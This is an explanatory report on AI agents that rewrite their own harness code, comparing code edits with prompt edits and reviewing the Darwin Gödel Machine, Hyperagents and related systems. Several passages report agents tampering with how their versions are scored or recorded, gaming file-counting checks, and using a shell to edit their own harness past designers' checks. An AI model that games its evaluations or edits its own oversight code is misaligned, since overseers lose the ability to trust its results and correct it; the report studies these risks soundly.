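# AI agents that rewrite their own source code, and what they can repair that text edits cannot

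## What an agent is made of and which parts can be changed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run commands, search the web, read the results and try again. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. The software, called the harness, supplies the input text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and repeats the cycle until the job ends.

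Some agents also edit their own parts after repeated failures so that later runs go differently. In some systems these edits change only text, such as the instructions the model reads before each task, while in others they change the source code of the harness. Research on these agents has grown quickly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 108 methods for coding agents alone, two from 2023 and 75 from the first three quarters of 2026.

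The formula "agent = model + harness" came into use only in early 2026, and people use the word "harness" loosely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a reading of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness, including prompts. Other papers use "scaffold" for much the same thing. Comparing text edits with code edits requires a narrower definition, in which the harness is the program, and the prompts, notes and written procedures it loads are text artefacts.

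The program can be small. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest of the eleven, has a harness of roughly 100 lines of Python: a loop, one prompt template, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and the number of steps. Its reported benchmark scores fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the systems were tested with different models and on different dates. Most of the extra code in a larger harness is for safety, error recovery, cost control and support for user extensions.

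### One request, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the steps taken by Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive. The context contains standing instructions for the particular model, definitions of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and whatever else the user has plugged in), a message describing the sandbox that confines shell commands, any instructions the user has on file, a note of the current folder, and finally the sentence about the diagram. The harness then sends all of this to the model.

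The model outputs either a final answer or a request to run a tool. Here the output is a request to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the resulting text to the list, and calls the model again with the longer list. It keeps the old list as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. When OpenAI first added support for outside tools, a bug made the harness list them in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse.

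All this appending is necessary because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a stateless engine that needs a persistent structure around it to work autonomously. The harness therefore stores the state. It also ends the cycle when the model produces a message for the user instead of requesting a tool. If the conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces the list with a shorter version, a step called compaction, so that the next call fits within the model's limit.

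The sandbox shows how text and code can deal with the same subject and do different work. Codex gives the model a prose description of which folders it may write to. Separately, code confines the shell commands themselves. Rewriting the prose may change what the model attempts; what a command is able to do depends on the code. (The confinement covers only Codex's own shell tool. Outside tools have to bring their own guards.)

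Barbaste and colleagues divide the work of a harness into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model provider, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extension points for users. Not all eleven systems include every subsystem. Mini-SWE-agent, for example, has no sub-agents to coordinate.

### Weights, text and code

Three kinds of part are open to change, and they differ in what carries them out.

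Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Changing them takes further training, and developers who rent a model through an API often have no access to them. Some agents alter weights, but editing any other part of an agent leaves its model unchanged.

Text artefacts include prompts, skill files (stored written procedures for particular kinds of task) and memory notes. The model reads these but may not follow them. A workflow graph, which sets the order of model and tool calls, is also a text artefact, but a fixed engine in the harness, not the model, follows it.

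A source-level edit changes the harness code, which runs on the computer like any other program. If that code cuts tool outputs to a certain length before the model receives them, it does so whether or not the model has information about the limit.

Published counts use categories that don't quite match this division. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 108 methods and found that 51 mainly change "assets" (memory, skills, tools, context), 43 change architecture (harness, workflow, the organisation of several agents) and 14 change model weights. Assets include tools, which are usually code, and architecture includes workflows, which may be plain text files, so we can't tell from these figures how many systems edit code.

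### How an agent comes to change itself

The different designs use much the same loop. The system collects records of its own runs, especially the failures. A proposer, usually a language model and sometimes the agent itself, reads the records and writes a changed version of the agent, called a candidate. The proposer may change only the editable surface, meaning the files or components that the designers have opened to it. An evaluator, which can be a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person, then scores the candidate. A careful evaluator also checks for regressions, which are tasks that worked before the change and fail after it. Later runs use the candidate if it passes and the old version if it doesn't. Some systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, also keep an archive of earlier versions that they can modify to produce new ones.

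Zhou and colleagues put the loop into symbols. Let A be the agent's configuration: its assets, architecture and weights. One run on a task yields z, the software that the agent produced for the user; τ, the record of what it did and observed; and f, feedback such as test results. An update rule U turns the old configuration and the experience into a candidate,

A′ = U(A, τ, f),

and the next round uses A′ if the candidate is accepted and A otherwise.

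Only the configuration carries over. The software z belongs to the user, so an agent does not change itself by writing code for customers, however good that code is. AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites candidate algorithms and an evaluator scores them, falls outside the subject by the same test, because it improves the algorithms but leaves the agent unchanged.

Not everything an agent stores counts as a change to it. Ren and colleagues separate the passing state of a run, such as the dialogue so far or a half-finished plan, from the configuration that outlasts the run. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*. Adding entries to a log, or compacting a long conversation under fixed rules, does not change the agent. Learning a reusable procedure from the log can change it, provided that a later run loads the result. They also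 distinguish self-evolution, the process of updating, from self-improvement, a gain established by comparison, though others use the two terms interchangeably.

Agents also write code for themselves while working, such as a temporary tool or a quick test, and this code falls between the user's software and the agent's own parts. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate element, alongside the model's abilities and the infrastructure that comes with the system. Whether such code changes the agent depends on whether it is kept for later runs. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* reports that the company's staff kept seeing its model, Claude, write the same styling script again. Each copy was task code, but the script would become part of the agent if it were saved in a folder that later runs can load.

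The two definitions differ on tools that last for only one task. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within the same task, while Wei and colleagues require reuse in a later run. The stricter rule seems better when the concern is inherited changes, because a bad tool that disappears with its task cannot affect the next one.

Wei and colleagues' definition also bars a candidate from modifying the final assessment, which includes the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records behind the result. The candidate may still revise its own provisional checks. This is a requirement for how such a system should work, and a particular system may not meet it.

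### Borderline cases

Wei and colleagues classify an edit by the role of the part it changes, regardless of the language that part is written in. This works better than sorting edits by file type, because source files can contain prompts and skill folders can contain programs. For example, tidying an agent's stored notes changes text that the model will read, while editing the function that selects which notes to retrieve changes the harness.

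The open standard Agent Skills defines a skill as a folder with one required file of instructions and an optional subfolder of scripts, so a skill can contain both text and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how skills are loaded. The prompt at first contains only each skill's name and description, and the model opens the full instructions when a task appears to need them. One skill, for filling in PDF forms, includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields. The model can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

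Such a script is code, and Wei and colleagues class stored functions of this kind as executable changes, but it is not part of the harness. It runs when the model chooses to call it, through a tool that the harness already provides, and it does not change the loop, the permissions or the compaction rule. A skill with scripts therefore has some of the reliability of code but can do only what a tool can do. The exception is a script that edits the agent itself, such as the skills Ren and colleagues allow for that patch the agent's own scaffold. Such a patch is a source-level edit wherever the script is stored.

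How often skills include code varies between collections. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a single instruction file with no code as the dominant pattern in practice. In the research library that *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) documents, 105 of 163 skills have files in their script folders, which hold 651 files, 527 of them Python. A library for scientists is probably not typical. Still, an experiment that claims to change "only skills" may have let its agent write a lot of code, so a fair comparison with source-level editing has to establish whether it did.

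In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) find some workflow graphs written as ordinary program code, with the graph implicit in the order of the statements, some as structured or plain text, and some as explicit graphs with typed parts. Under the rule of role, the notation is irrelevant. Python that only arranges existing steps through a fixed interface counts as a text artefact, while rewriting what a step does, or the engine that runs the steps, is a source-level edit. Yue and colleagues also distinguish the reusable template from the graph that a system uses in one run. An agent that creates a new graph for each request and then discards it has made no lasting change.

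Prompts inside source files pose the opposite problem, because they are stored with code but function as text. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its model-specific instructions in the same repository as its program and ships the two together. To change an instruction, a developer edits the repository and builds a new version, as with any code change, but the instruction has an effect only when the model reads it. The code that picks which instructions to insert, and where, belongs to the harness. Permission to edit source code therefore does not prove that a system's gains came from code. The proposer may have only reworded prompts, so the actual changes have to be checked.

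Settings files are another part of an agent that can be changed. Barbaste and colleagues found developers moving rules of behaviour out of prompts and into configuration over a single quarter of 2026. Because the harness, rather than the model, acts on a setting such as a length threshold, a new value takes effect reliably. But a setting can select only among behaviours that the code already supports, so adding a new one still means editing the program.

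### Where builders and critics disagree

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that an agent should be able to edit its own harness code. They say that this code routes messages, sets the order in which automatic routines run and handles session state, so rewriting a prompt cannot fix a fault in any of these. They add that a code edit can do anything a text edit can, but not vice versa.

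*EvoSkill* (2026) presents a system that improves an agent by discovering and refining skills rather than optimising prompts or codebases. The paper argues that skills are structured and easy to interpret, build up over time, and carry over to other tasks.

Sceptics question how large the gains are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether the search produced a better harness or found answers to the test tasks by attempting them many times. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), the average advantage of optimised harnesses over the original was smaller on all three benchmarks with the largest number of attempts tested per task than with a single attempt.

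Other researchers focus less on how much an agent may edit than on keeping its checks out of reach. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) found that real runs of different agents repeatedly produced harness tampering. This means any change, intended or not, that breaks the integrity of how versions are run, scored, recorded, chosen or passed on. The system in *Infinity Machine* (2026) puts grading in a kernel that the agent cannot edit and rejects any candidate that alters a kernel file by even a single byte. Yet two of the graders written by its human operator could be exploited for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

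## The argument that code edits reach more repairs than text edits

The argument for letting agents edit code began as a point about search. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the automatic design of agents into three parts: a search space (the set of agents a method can represent), an algorithm for exploring that space, and a function for scoring the agents it finds. A method can't find an agent outside its search space. Promptbreeder, an earlier system, varies only an agent's prompts, so it can't produce an agent with a different workflow.

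Hu and colleagues proposed searching over programs instead. Python, like most programming languages, is Turing-complete, so with enough time and memory a Python program can carry out any computation a computer can. Since an agent is a program that calls a model, a search over Python programs could in principle find any agent, with any prompts, tools and workflow. They also favored code for practical reasons, since people can read it, a search can build on existing software, and language models already write code well.

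To test the idea, they had GPT-4 write new agents, each as one Python function inside a fixed framework of under 100 lines, and ran the agents on GPT-3.5. The best agent for maths problems scored 53.4%, against 30.6% for a method that optimised only prompts. On science questions the scores were 34.6% and 32.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Both models are now several generations old. The functions mostly arranged calls to a model, for example to produce several answers, refine them and combine the best. Much of that counts as workflow under this report's definitions, so the result supports searching beyond prompts more than it supports rewriting a harness.

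Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same reasoning to an agent that edits its own code repository. Cai and colleagues then extended it to deployed agents in the MOSS paper. They argue that source code is Turing-complete and that it covers every text edit and more. They also argue that code changes take effect deterministically, without depending on the model to read and obey them, and that their effect does not fade as the context fills up, whereas a prompt or memory note competes with everything else the model has to read.

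### The argument in symbols

Let M be the model, H the harness and T the text artefacts. Write B(M, H, T) for the agent's behaviour, meaning what it does, and how often, on each task it might receive. Text edits can reach the set

R_text = { B(M, H, T′) : T′ is any text },

and code edits, together with text edits, can reach

R_code = { B(M, H′, T′) : H′ is any harness, T′ is any text }.

The second set contains the first, because H′ can be H. This holds even if the proposer is not allowed to edit the text files, since a new harness can contain the new prompt as a string and use that instead of the file.

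For the second set to be strictly larger, it must contain at least one behaviour that no T′ produces under the old harness. Such behaviours are easy to find. A harness that waits ten seconds before its first call to the model is one, because at that point the model has read nothing. But nobody needs that wait, so strictness alone says little about repairs. Let G be the set of behaviours in which the fault is gone and everything that used to work still works. Code access is necessary for a repair when

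R_text ∩ G = ∅ and R_code ∩ G ≠ ∅.

G includes how often the repair must work. A prompt that prevents a fault nine times in ten counts as a repair only if that rate is good enough.

The model M is the same in both sets, so both kinds of edit may fail to fix a fault that comes from the model. Two of the four possible verdicts in MOSS allow for this by stopping the attempt, one because the model has reached the limit of its ability and the other because no patch within the current harness can fix the failure.

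The size of R_text also depends on what the designers count as text. In *PACE* (2026), a system for agents built on small models, the prompt editor can change only the role, the requirements, the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and the response format. A separate editor can add, change or delete functions and classes. Many repairs are beyond a prompt editor this limited. An agent that is also allowed to write skills with attached scripts can do much more without changing its harness.

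### Three failures

An agent that writes quarterly summaries might be told to "use the latest figures". The model keeps opening the most recently saved file, which is sometimes a corrected file from an older quarter. The harness delivered the full instruction and ran the model's commands, so the source code needs no repair. Rewording the instruction to specify the most recent quarter fixes the fault.

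Suppose the harness cuts every tool result to 10,000 characters, and the agent needs an error message at the end of a 40,000-character log. The model never receives the message. A prompt can still get around this by instructing the model to read long files in pieces, with commands that print a range of lines. This takes at least four calls instead of one, and works only when the model follows the instruction. It fails if a tool can return a record only as a whole and the agent has no other way to fetch it. A code edit could raise the limit, or make the harness save the full result to a file and give the model the path.

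The third failure involves hooks, which are small programs that a harness runs at set points. Suppose an agent on a chat service runs two hooks on each incoming message before it calls the model. One masks account numbers and the other writes the message to a permanent log. If the logging hook runs first, the unmasked account numbers end up in the log. No prompt, skill or memory note can change the order, because both hooks have finished by the time the model reads anything. A prompt could tell the model to clean the log afterwards, if it has access, but a backup might already have copied the numbers.

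In OpenClaw, the open-source agent system on which Cai and colleagues tested MOSS, hooks for the same event run one after another, highest priority number first. Hooks with equal numbers run in the order they were registered. A plugin's code sets the number, so changing one digit might be enough to fix the order. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead runs all the hooks for an event in parallel, so there is no order to correct, and a developer who needs masking to come before logging has to put both steps into one script.

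Whether a text edit can make a repair therefore depends on the harness. If OpenClaw's developers moved the priority numbers into a settings file, an agent with permission to edit settings could fix the hook order without changing the program. Cai and colleagues expect failures of this kind to make up a growing share as harnesses become more complex. That is plausible, because a 100-line harness like mini-SWE-agent has no hooks to put in the wrong order, but they don't count such failures.

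### What an agent with a shell can already do

Turing-completeness does not distinguish code edits from text edits. An agent with a shell can write and run any program, and a prompt can tell it which program to write. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that, even without a shell, there is a single Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. It does not prove that any model in use is such a Transformer. But the claim that code can express any computation is also about what is possible in principle, and in that sense it holds for prompts too.

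The remaining difference is when a program runs and what starts it. With a shell, the agent could write a perfect masking program, but it would protect the log only if it ran after the message arrived and before it was logged, and only the harness acts at that moment. A source-level edit can change what happens before the model receives its input, after it produces its output, and between calls, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

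There is one way around this. If the shell can write to the harness's own files, someone can use the prompt to instruct the agent to open the plugin and swap the two numbers. The agent then edits the source code without whatever checks the designers had put around such edits.

### How long a written rule holds

The difference matters most for rules that have to hold on every turn. Suppose a model follows a written rule on 98% of turns, and each turn is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n turns without a violation is 0.98ⁿ. For 50 turns that is about 0.36, so only 36% of runs keep the rule from start to finish, even though the average run has just one violation. Longer runs need a much higher rate per turn:

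| Rule followed per turn | Clean runs, 10 turns | Clean runs, 50 turns | Clean runs, 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, give a general version. Their system takes rules out of an agent's prompt and turns them into coded checks between the stages of a task. Suppose a task has m required steps, and the model follows the instruction for step r with probability q_r(C) when its context has size C. If the steps are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is

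φ_text(C) = ∏ q_r(C) ≤ q̄(C)ᵐ,

where q̄(C) is the highest of the individual probabilities. For coded checks, each with a probability δ of judging wrongly, they give

φ_code = (1 − δ)ᵐ.

The size of the context does not appear in the second formula, and if the checks never err the result is 1.

Both formulas simplify what happens in practice. Violations may cluster, because a model that has broken a rule once can copy its own earlier output. In the extreme case, 2% of runs break the rule on every turn and the rest never do. The average violation rate is the same, but 98% of runs are clean instead of 36%.

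The second formula also leaves out the runs that never get past a check. When a stage fails its check, StateGate sends the agent a list of what is missing and reruns the stage. It stops the task after a set number of retries. The code prevents a run from moving on without the required evidence, but it can't ensure that the agent produces that evidence or that the evidence is any good. If a check only counts files, an agent can pass it by writing enough files, regardless of their contents.

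Many rules can't become checks. Huang and colleagues move a rule out of the prompt only if it passes four tests. A program must be able to decide whether the agent has met the rule. Proof that the agent met it must exist in a lasting form, such as a file. The rule must apply at the boundary between two stages, not just once within a stage. And deleting the sentence from the prompt must not remove anything else, such as background knowledge the model needs. A rule like "keep the tone friendly" fails the first test and stays in the prompt.

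A coded check applies every time, even when the rule is wrong. Suppose a check forbids changes to a certain file, but the user needs that file changed on one turn in a hundred. In about 40% of 50-turn runs, the check will block legitimate work at least once. A model given the same rule as text might make an exception because the user had asked for the change. On some of the 2% of turns where a model departs from a written rule, it may be right to do so.

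Code that runs deterministically may still not do what its developers wanted. Anthropic calls hooks in Claude Code "deterministic" because they run at set points without the model choosing to run them. But a hook set to run on the file-editing tools will miss a file that the model changes through a shell command, and on most events, if a hook crashes with an unexpected error code, the action goes ahead. OpenClaw blocks a tool call when the hook that should check it fails or takes longer than 15 seconds, but if a hook on outgoing messages fails, the system records the error and skips the hook.

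Some code edits still depend on the model. For decisions that need judgement, Claude Code has a type of hook that sends a question to a model and acts on the answer. The harness guarantees that the question is sent, but not that the answer is right. Part of MOSS's repair to OpenClaw was a hint added to certain tool results, which helps only if the model acts on it.

### Whether text fades and code does not

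There is good evidence that models follow some written rules less well as a conversation grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave twelve models a scripted debugging conversation with eight formatting rules near the start. Under the simplest condition, Mistral Large 3 followed a rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number in every trial at both turns. Gemma 4 31B broke none of the rules in that condition. Each percentage comes from 30 trials. Some of the drop may be due to the model copying its own earlier bullet points, and it may have kept including the incident number partly because its earlier answers contained it.

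*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other studies that found a decline, one of them within eight rounds of conversation. Keeping the rule available to the model may not prevent the decline, because a model can recall a rule correctly and still produce output that breaks it (*When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, 2026).

The extent of the decline is less clear. Huang and colleagues assume that the chance of a model following an instruction falls towards zero as the context grows without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) instead models drift as a process that settles at a stable level, which interventions can shift. The Gemma result also counts against a universal law of decline. Cai and colleagues are right that text instructions can lose influence, but how much they lose depends on the model and the rule.

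Gamage suggests repeating the rules at intervals. A harness can do this automatically. Anthropic describes a hook that puts important instructions back into the context each time Claude Code compacts a conversation. A rule that loses its effect over time may therefore need only a few lines of code to repeat it, rather than code to replace it. Repeating the rule this way still requires a code edit, unless the harness already has a setting for it.

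A code edit keeps its effect throughout a conversation, but it can go out of date when the model changes, because an edit that makes up for one model's weakness keeps running after a better model replaces it. When Hu and colleagues searched for agents that solve visual puzzles, the best one on GPT-3.5 had a complicated feedback stage and scored 13.7%, slightly ahead of a design with simpler feedback and more refinement at 12.7%. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the simpler design won by 48.3% to 38.7%. They suggest that GPT-3.5 needed the more complicated feedback because it was worse at judging and refining answers.

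### Whether a search will find the repair

An agent may not find a repair even if some program contains it. Suppose each proposed change has a probability s of being a sound repair. The chance of at least one sound repair among N independent proposals is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. For the hooks in the wrong order, s is zero for text edits, so no number of attempts will help. For the truncated log, both kinds of edit can work, and s may well be higher for text, because adding a sentence to a working agent's prompt can break it in fewer ways than changing its code can. If s were 10% for text and 1% for code, twenty proposals would include a repair 88% of the time for text and 18% for code. Those values of s are invented, and the reachability argument does not supply real ones beyond showing that s is zero in some cases.

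A search space that contains every program also includes broken ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards new versions that don't compile or that can no longer edit code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search may get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no nearby change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Cai and colleagues concede that undirected changes to a large codebase are rarely useful, so MOSS ties each attempt to a batch of recorded failures.

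*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested how well the search over programs works. It kept the search space of Hu and colleagues and varied which earlier designs the proposer was given before writing each new agent. When the proposer was given every earlier design, as in the original method, the best agent averaged 52.2 points across four benchmarks. When it was given only the seven starting designs, and none of its own attempts, the average was 55.9. The best starting design scored 49.0 without any search. On the science questions, the original method scored 29.7 and the starting design scored 30.0, so searching a space that in principle contained every possible agent gained nothing there.

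The search was also expensive. El and colleagues found that the better agents would recover their design cost after about 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks, and never on the other two. All four benchmarks used short question-answering tasks, which have no session state to corrupt and no hooks to run out of order, so the results are weak evidence about the faults for which code access matters most.

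Code access makes unusual repairs possible, but fully testing every candidate takes a lot of compute. A system with a large search space may therefore use a model to screen out weak candidates first. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model biased toward familiar edits can remove the unusual ones before anyone has tested them.

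## How agents that rewrite their own code work

Most later self-editing agents are based on the Darwin Gödel Machine or compared with it. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't require a proof and instead tests each new version on programming tasks.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

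The search starts with a single, deliberately simple agent. It has a model whose weights never change, a short prompt that gives the location of a code repository and a problem to solve, and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other can view and edit only whole files, so the model has to rewrite an entire file to change one line.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent, the agent that will edit itself. Zhang and colleagues make the choice at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its test tasks, and n of its children can still edit code, its weight is

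w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the search picks the better agent roughly ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection, so the search can return to an old version that looked unpromising.

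The system then diagnoses a weakness in the parent, usually starting from a task drawn at random from those the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the patch the parent submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. The prompt instructs it to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, rather than a fix for that task, and to write the proposal as a GitHub issue, the usual format for bug reports and feature requests. Since o1 has access to the hidden tests, its proposal could in principle include the answers. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits and found no sign of this.

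The parent then receives the issue as an ordinary programming task, with its own source code as the repository. It is not given the failed task. The edited repository is the child agent.

Testing in stages saves money. Each child attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit a codebase go on to 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems from real Python projects, a child attempts another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the two best agents so far. Every child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The agents can't edit the code that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

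### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the search in 2025 with models that their developers have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the tasks in Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, scores had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

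The agents improved their editing tool so that it could show a range of lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also changed their workflow so that later versions made several attempts at a task, used earlier attempts to guide the next, and had a model choose the best result.

Some of this did not need access to the code. The original agent's shell could already print a range of lines, and the shell tool's description included the command, so a better prompt might have led the model to use it more. A prompt can also ask the model to try again, but choosing among several attempts needed a change to the code. The original agent's shell had no internet access, so only the harness could call a second model to judge the results.

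To find out which parts of the search mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran restricted versions of it:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

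The Polyglot scores here come from a small subset of tasks, which is why the full system's 38.0% is higher than its 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

The version that always edits the best agent imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published in 2025. That system also uses one agent to solve coding problems and edit its own code, but it has no branching archive. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the idea inside their own search, so the 39.7% score is for their reimplementation, not the original system. They argue that branching helps because a useful change may lower the score at first. On the path to their best SWE-bench agent, the score dropped below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56, so a search that only extends the best agent would have abandoned that path.

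The versions compared ran for the same number of rounds, but the full search cost more than twice as much as either the version in which the original agent makes every edit or the version without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the Polyglot search, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent improved on its starting agent by much less, scoring 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot is roughly three exercises.

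SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value as a test. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes the audit and rates the benchmark "Flawed". Models have also improved so much that the gain from 20% to 50% means less than it did. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified both with a 49-line harness and with a much longer one that it had developed for itself.

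### Letting the agent change how it proposes edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that decides what it should improve, including the prompt its designers wrote for o1. The design also depends on the agent's tasks requiring the same skill as editing its own code. Fixing someone else's repository and fixing one's own code are both programming, so an agent that improves at one should improve at the other. Getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poems, would not make it better at editing its own code.

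*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent replaces the fixed diagnosis step. It receives the location of the code, the earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left, and the model chooses what to read and change. In the main experiments, the designers still fix how the system chooses parents and scores agents.

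In coding, this freedom made little difference. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of about 18 points, compared with 16.5 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two systems started from different agents, so a closer comparison is difficult.

The other tests were further from programming. In one, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but the final test was to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests:

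| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents scored higher than the hand-adapted version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The editable procedure did save people the work of rewriting the diagnosis prompt for each new field. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. An existing reviewer agent built by people scored 0.630.

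Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether what the system had learned about making edits carried over to a new task. They took meta agents from the earlier runs, stopped them from changing further, and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. The median gain was zero for the original meta agent and 0.630 for those from the earlier runs. Moving only the meta agent to the new task gave 0.620, and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the code that makes the edits.

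That code included a store of notes for later rounds and a tracker that recorded each version's score and calculated whether recent versions were improving. One note recorded that a version had judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, and suggested combining it with a more balanced version. A later note recorded that the correction had gone too far, with the agent now accepting 94% of papers. Adding the store required a change to the program, although the notes in it are text.

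Earlier experience may mainly give the meta agents a head start. When they could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant.

### How a 49-line harness grew

Xu's system is even simpler, with no separate diagnosis model, no archive, and no rule that a new version must score better than the old one. The same model, running on the same harness, attempts a batch of tasks and then edits the harness in a new session. Improving the harness therefore also changes the conditions under which the model writes its next edit.

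Each of the first five rounds used 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks covering terminal work, office documents, customer service at a bank, software repair and general assistance. After attempting the tasks, the model received the complete records of its successful and failed runs, along with its notes from earlier rounds. The limit on added lines fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. The outer program accepted an edit if it stayed within the limit, modified only the harness, changed something besides the notes, and passed a trial run with a stand-in for the model.

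The starting harness was a single Python file with a few sentences of prompt, a shell tool and a loop. It had no time limits, no error recovery, and no way to shorten long outputs or conversations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it grew from 49 lines to 430 in five rounds, then to 524 after two more rounds on a different benchmark. After five rounds, the harnesses of the four models Xu tested ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines.

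Much of the early growth was the same for all four models. Each added code in the first round to cut long tool outputs and compact long conversations, and each had time limits on commands by the end of the second. Three also added a completion check in the second round. The original harness ended a task whenever the model replied without calling a tool, even if the model had described its answer without saving it. The check prompts the model to confirm that it has delivered the required files or messages.

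In the third round, GPT-5.6 Sol turned this check into a separate review. The harness now cleared the conversation, kept the original task and the files, and had the model inspect the result. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its notes that it did this because a model rechecking its work in the same conversation tends to repeat its earlier reasoning. For tasks that involved talking to a user, the harness kept the conversation so that the agent wouldn't repeat actions it had already taken.

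On tasks held out from the search, the average score across the five benchmarks rose for three of the four models:

| Model | 49-line harness | After five rounds | Developer-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 (Codex) |

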